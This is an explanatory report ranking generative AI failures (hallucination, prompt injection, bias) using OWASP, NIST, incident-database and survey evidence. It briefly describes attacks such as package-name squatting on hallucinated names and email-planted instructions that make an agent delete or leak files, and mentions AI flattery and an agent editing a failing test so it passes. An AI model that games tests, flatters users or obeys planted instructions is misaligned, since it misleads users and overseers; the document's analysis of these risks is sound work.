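Preference training can make a model less offensive, but it may also reduce variety. Suppose raters prefer a story about a nurse called Sarah to the same story with a nurse called Maria 55% of the time. A model trained only to maximise the predicted preference would call every nurse Sarah, even though raters preferred Maria 45% of the time. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its starting point, which should preserve some variety.

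The argument doesn't show how much variety a real model loses, and accuracy tests could miss the loss. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of evaluation while output variety fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level. Bajaj does not attribute the drop to preference training.

Attackers can also exploit hallucination by registering a software package under a name that models tend to invent and waiting for a programmer or a coding agent to install it.

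### Three meanings of "dominant"

A failure could be dominant because it is the most common, does the most harm, or is the hardest to repair. Suppose the bank's LLM writes 100,000 letters a year, and 1,000 of them contain an invented reason. Correcting these costs £20 each, or £20,000 in total. One planted instruction also makes the LLM leak files, which costs the bank £50,000. Hallucination is then 1,000 times as common as injection, but injection does 2.5 times as much harm. If a verifier catches 90% of the invented reasons and nothing comparable stops the injection, injection does 25 times as much harm as hallucination.

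Bias is harder to include in such a calculation. A slightly curt letter does little harm to its reader, but the same group of customers gets the curt letters every time.

### What experts put on their lists

NIST's 2024 generative AI profile lists twelve risks in alphabetical order. One is hallucination, which the profile calls confabulation, and another combines harmful bias with loss of variety. The profile covers prompt injection under information security. The list is evidence that all three failures matter, but it does not rank them.

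The best-known ranking is the list of the ten most serious risks for LLM applications by OWASP (2026), a software security foundation, which published a new edition in August. Prompt injection came first, as in earlier editions, and misinformation, which includes hallucination, came seventh. Bias has no entry of its own because the list covers security risks, and biased output is not usually a security problem.

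The ranking is based mostly on a vote by practitioners. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the vote counted for three-quarters of the ranking and incident data counted for the other quarter. The data covered 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. Misinformation ranked near the top in the incident data but near the bottom in the vote.

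Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that security teams work hard to stop injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences work, but it could also mean that few people have mounted serious attacks. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, the security company Forcepoint, like Google, found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns on the web, though Forcepoint saw templates that recurred across sites, which suggested organised tools. Comparing similar applications with and without defences would test OWASP's explanation better.

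The categories also overlap. Excessive agency, third on the list, means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its task needs. If instructions planted in an email make an agent delete files, whoever records the incident has to decide whether to classify it as prompt injection, excessive agency or both.

### What incident databases record

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) classified 499 publicly reported incidents by hand in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They assigned each incident every cause that applied, so the categories below can overlap.

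| Failure | Nearest category | Incidents | Problem with the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | Hallucination | 56 (11%) | Some false answers fall under other categories |
| Prompt injection | Weakness against adversarial prompting | 19 (4%) | Includes jailbreaks |
| Bias | Poor-quality training data | 25 (5%) | Includes other effects of bad data, and omits bias with other causes |
| Copying of training data | Problematic data collection and use | 86 (17%) | Includes privacy complaints |
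| Deliberate misuse | Malicious use | 198 (40%) | The system may have done what its user asked |

Sensational events such as deepfakes are over-represented in databases like these, and companies have little reason to report what they find in their own tests. The databases also define an incident as a single event. This definition fits a leaked file or a false citation, but it can miss bias, which may appear only across hundreds of outputs. The 25 incidents are therefore weak evidence that bias is rare.

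Many failures also go unnoticed for a long time. Bajaj judged that 53% of 36 public incidents were silent, meaning they were discovered only through a complaint, an audit or a manual review. The sample is small and excludes failures that nobody has discovered.

Even a complete record would not show which cause matters most, because some harms occur only when several causes combine. Li and colleagues attribute the false citations in court cases to both hallucination and improper use, since a lawyer who checked the output would have prevented the harm. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, describes severe harms caused by a combination of weak age checks, persuasive chatbot design and the lack of a crisis procedure.

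### What the public notices

*What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States. Each read one of 24 scenarios involving an imaginary AI tool. Half read only what the user was trying to do and said what might go wrong. The other half also read about a failure and judged how likely it was.

The researchers sorted the free-text answers into the categories from their study of incidents and added four based on the answers themselves: over-reliance, poor or unsatisfactory output, parroting and badly written prompts. When asked what might go wrong, 26.7% of participants mentioned hallucination and 27.8% mentioned poor output. They seldom mentioned malicious use or problematic data collection, the two most common causes in the incident study.

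These results probably overstate the importance of faults that users can see. Nearly all participants (93%) used generative AI, and in most scenarios they were asked to imagine themselves as the user, which would make misuse by others less likely to come to mind. The survey also had no scenario for adversarial prompting, because the researchers considered it redundant with malicious use and failed safeguards. That is reasonable for a jailbreak, but in an indirect injection the user is the victim, so the survey provides little evidence of how people perceive that risk.

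Its categories also divide hallucination and bias in debatable ways. In one scenario, the tool drafts a legal letter that cites non-existent precedents. The researchers classified this as a lack of transparency about the system's limits, with hallucination as another plausible answer. In another, the tool keeps describing a doctor as a woman after the user asks for a man. On experts' advice, they classified this as a failure to meet the user's expectations, but they classified racist stereotypes in character descriptions as a problem with the data.

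### Rivals that the records may miss

Misuse has by far the most recorded incidents, but whether it should be compared with the other failures depends on what counts as a failure. A model that writes a convincing fraudulent email on request has done what its user asked. Yang and colleagues exclude deliberate misuse because they study how models behave when people use them as intended. Jailbreaks fall between misuse and model failure, since the user is trying to cause the failure but the model still breaks its own rules.

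Flattery, where a model gives users the answers they want to hear, is harder to count. A flattering answer may contain a falsehood, which a researcher would probably record as a hallucination. It may also encourage a bad business plan using only true sentences, and then there may be no incident to report. Preference training could encourage flattery, because people may prefer answers that agree with them.

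An agent can also game a test, for example by editing a failing software test so that it passes. Bajaj describes a similar problem in training, where a model learns to score well on a measure of quality while the quality itself declines and the usual training signals all look normal. The study of 499 incidents has no separate category for flattery or gaming, so either could be more common than anything in the table above.

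### Language models and image generators

Hallucination is arguably the dominant failure in language models, if dominant means most frequent. It was the most common fault in the systems' own behaviour in the incident study, and misinformation was near the top of OWASP's incident record. Hallucination also caused more of the recorded harm to users than any other failure.

The case for calling prompt injection dominant depends on how much harm a successful attack can do and how hard such attacks are to rule out. It is strong for an agent that reads strangers' emails and can send files, but weak for a chatbot that has no tools and reads only what its user types.

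The lists and incident records support calling bias dominant less than they do the other two failures, but they are also the sources least suited to detecting bias. Direct tests suggest that it is widespread, since all 23 models in *StereoTales* produced harmful stereotypes. The total harm is unknown, so it is too early to call bias dominant or to dismiss it.

The problems rank differently for image generators. Prompt injection hardly arises for a stand-alone generator, which reads only its user's prompt. In the incident study, malicious use was the most common cause for every type of output except text. Many of those incidents involved sexual images of people who had not consented, and where Li and colleagues could identify the tool, it was built on an openly available model such as Stable Diffusion. A company's filters cannot stop a person who runs such a model on their own computer.

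Copying may also matter more than hallucination for image generators, though the 86 incidents of problematic data collection cover text as well as images and include privacy complaints. Bias is common in generated images but rarely produces a single event that someone would report. Hallucination is usually the least serious of these problems, because a user who notices a sixth finger can generate another image. It can be more serious in medical imaging, where a doctor reading a restored scan may have no way to tell that the model added a lesion.
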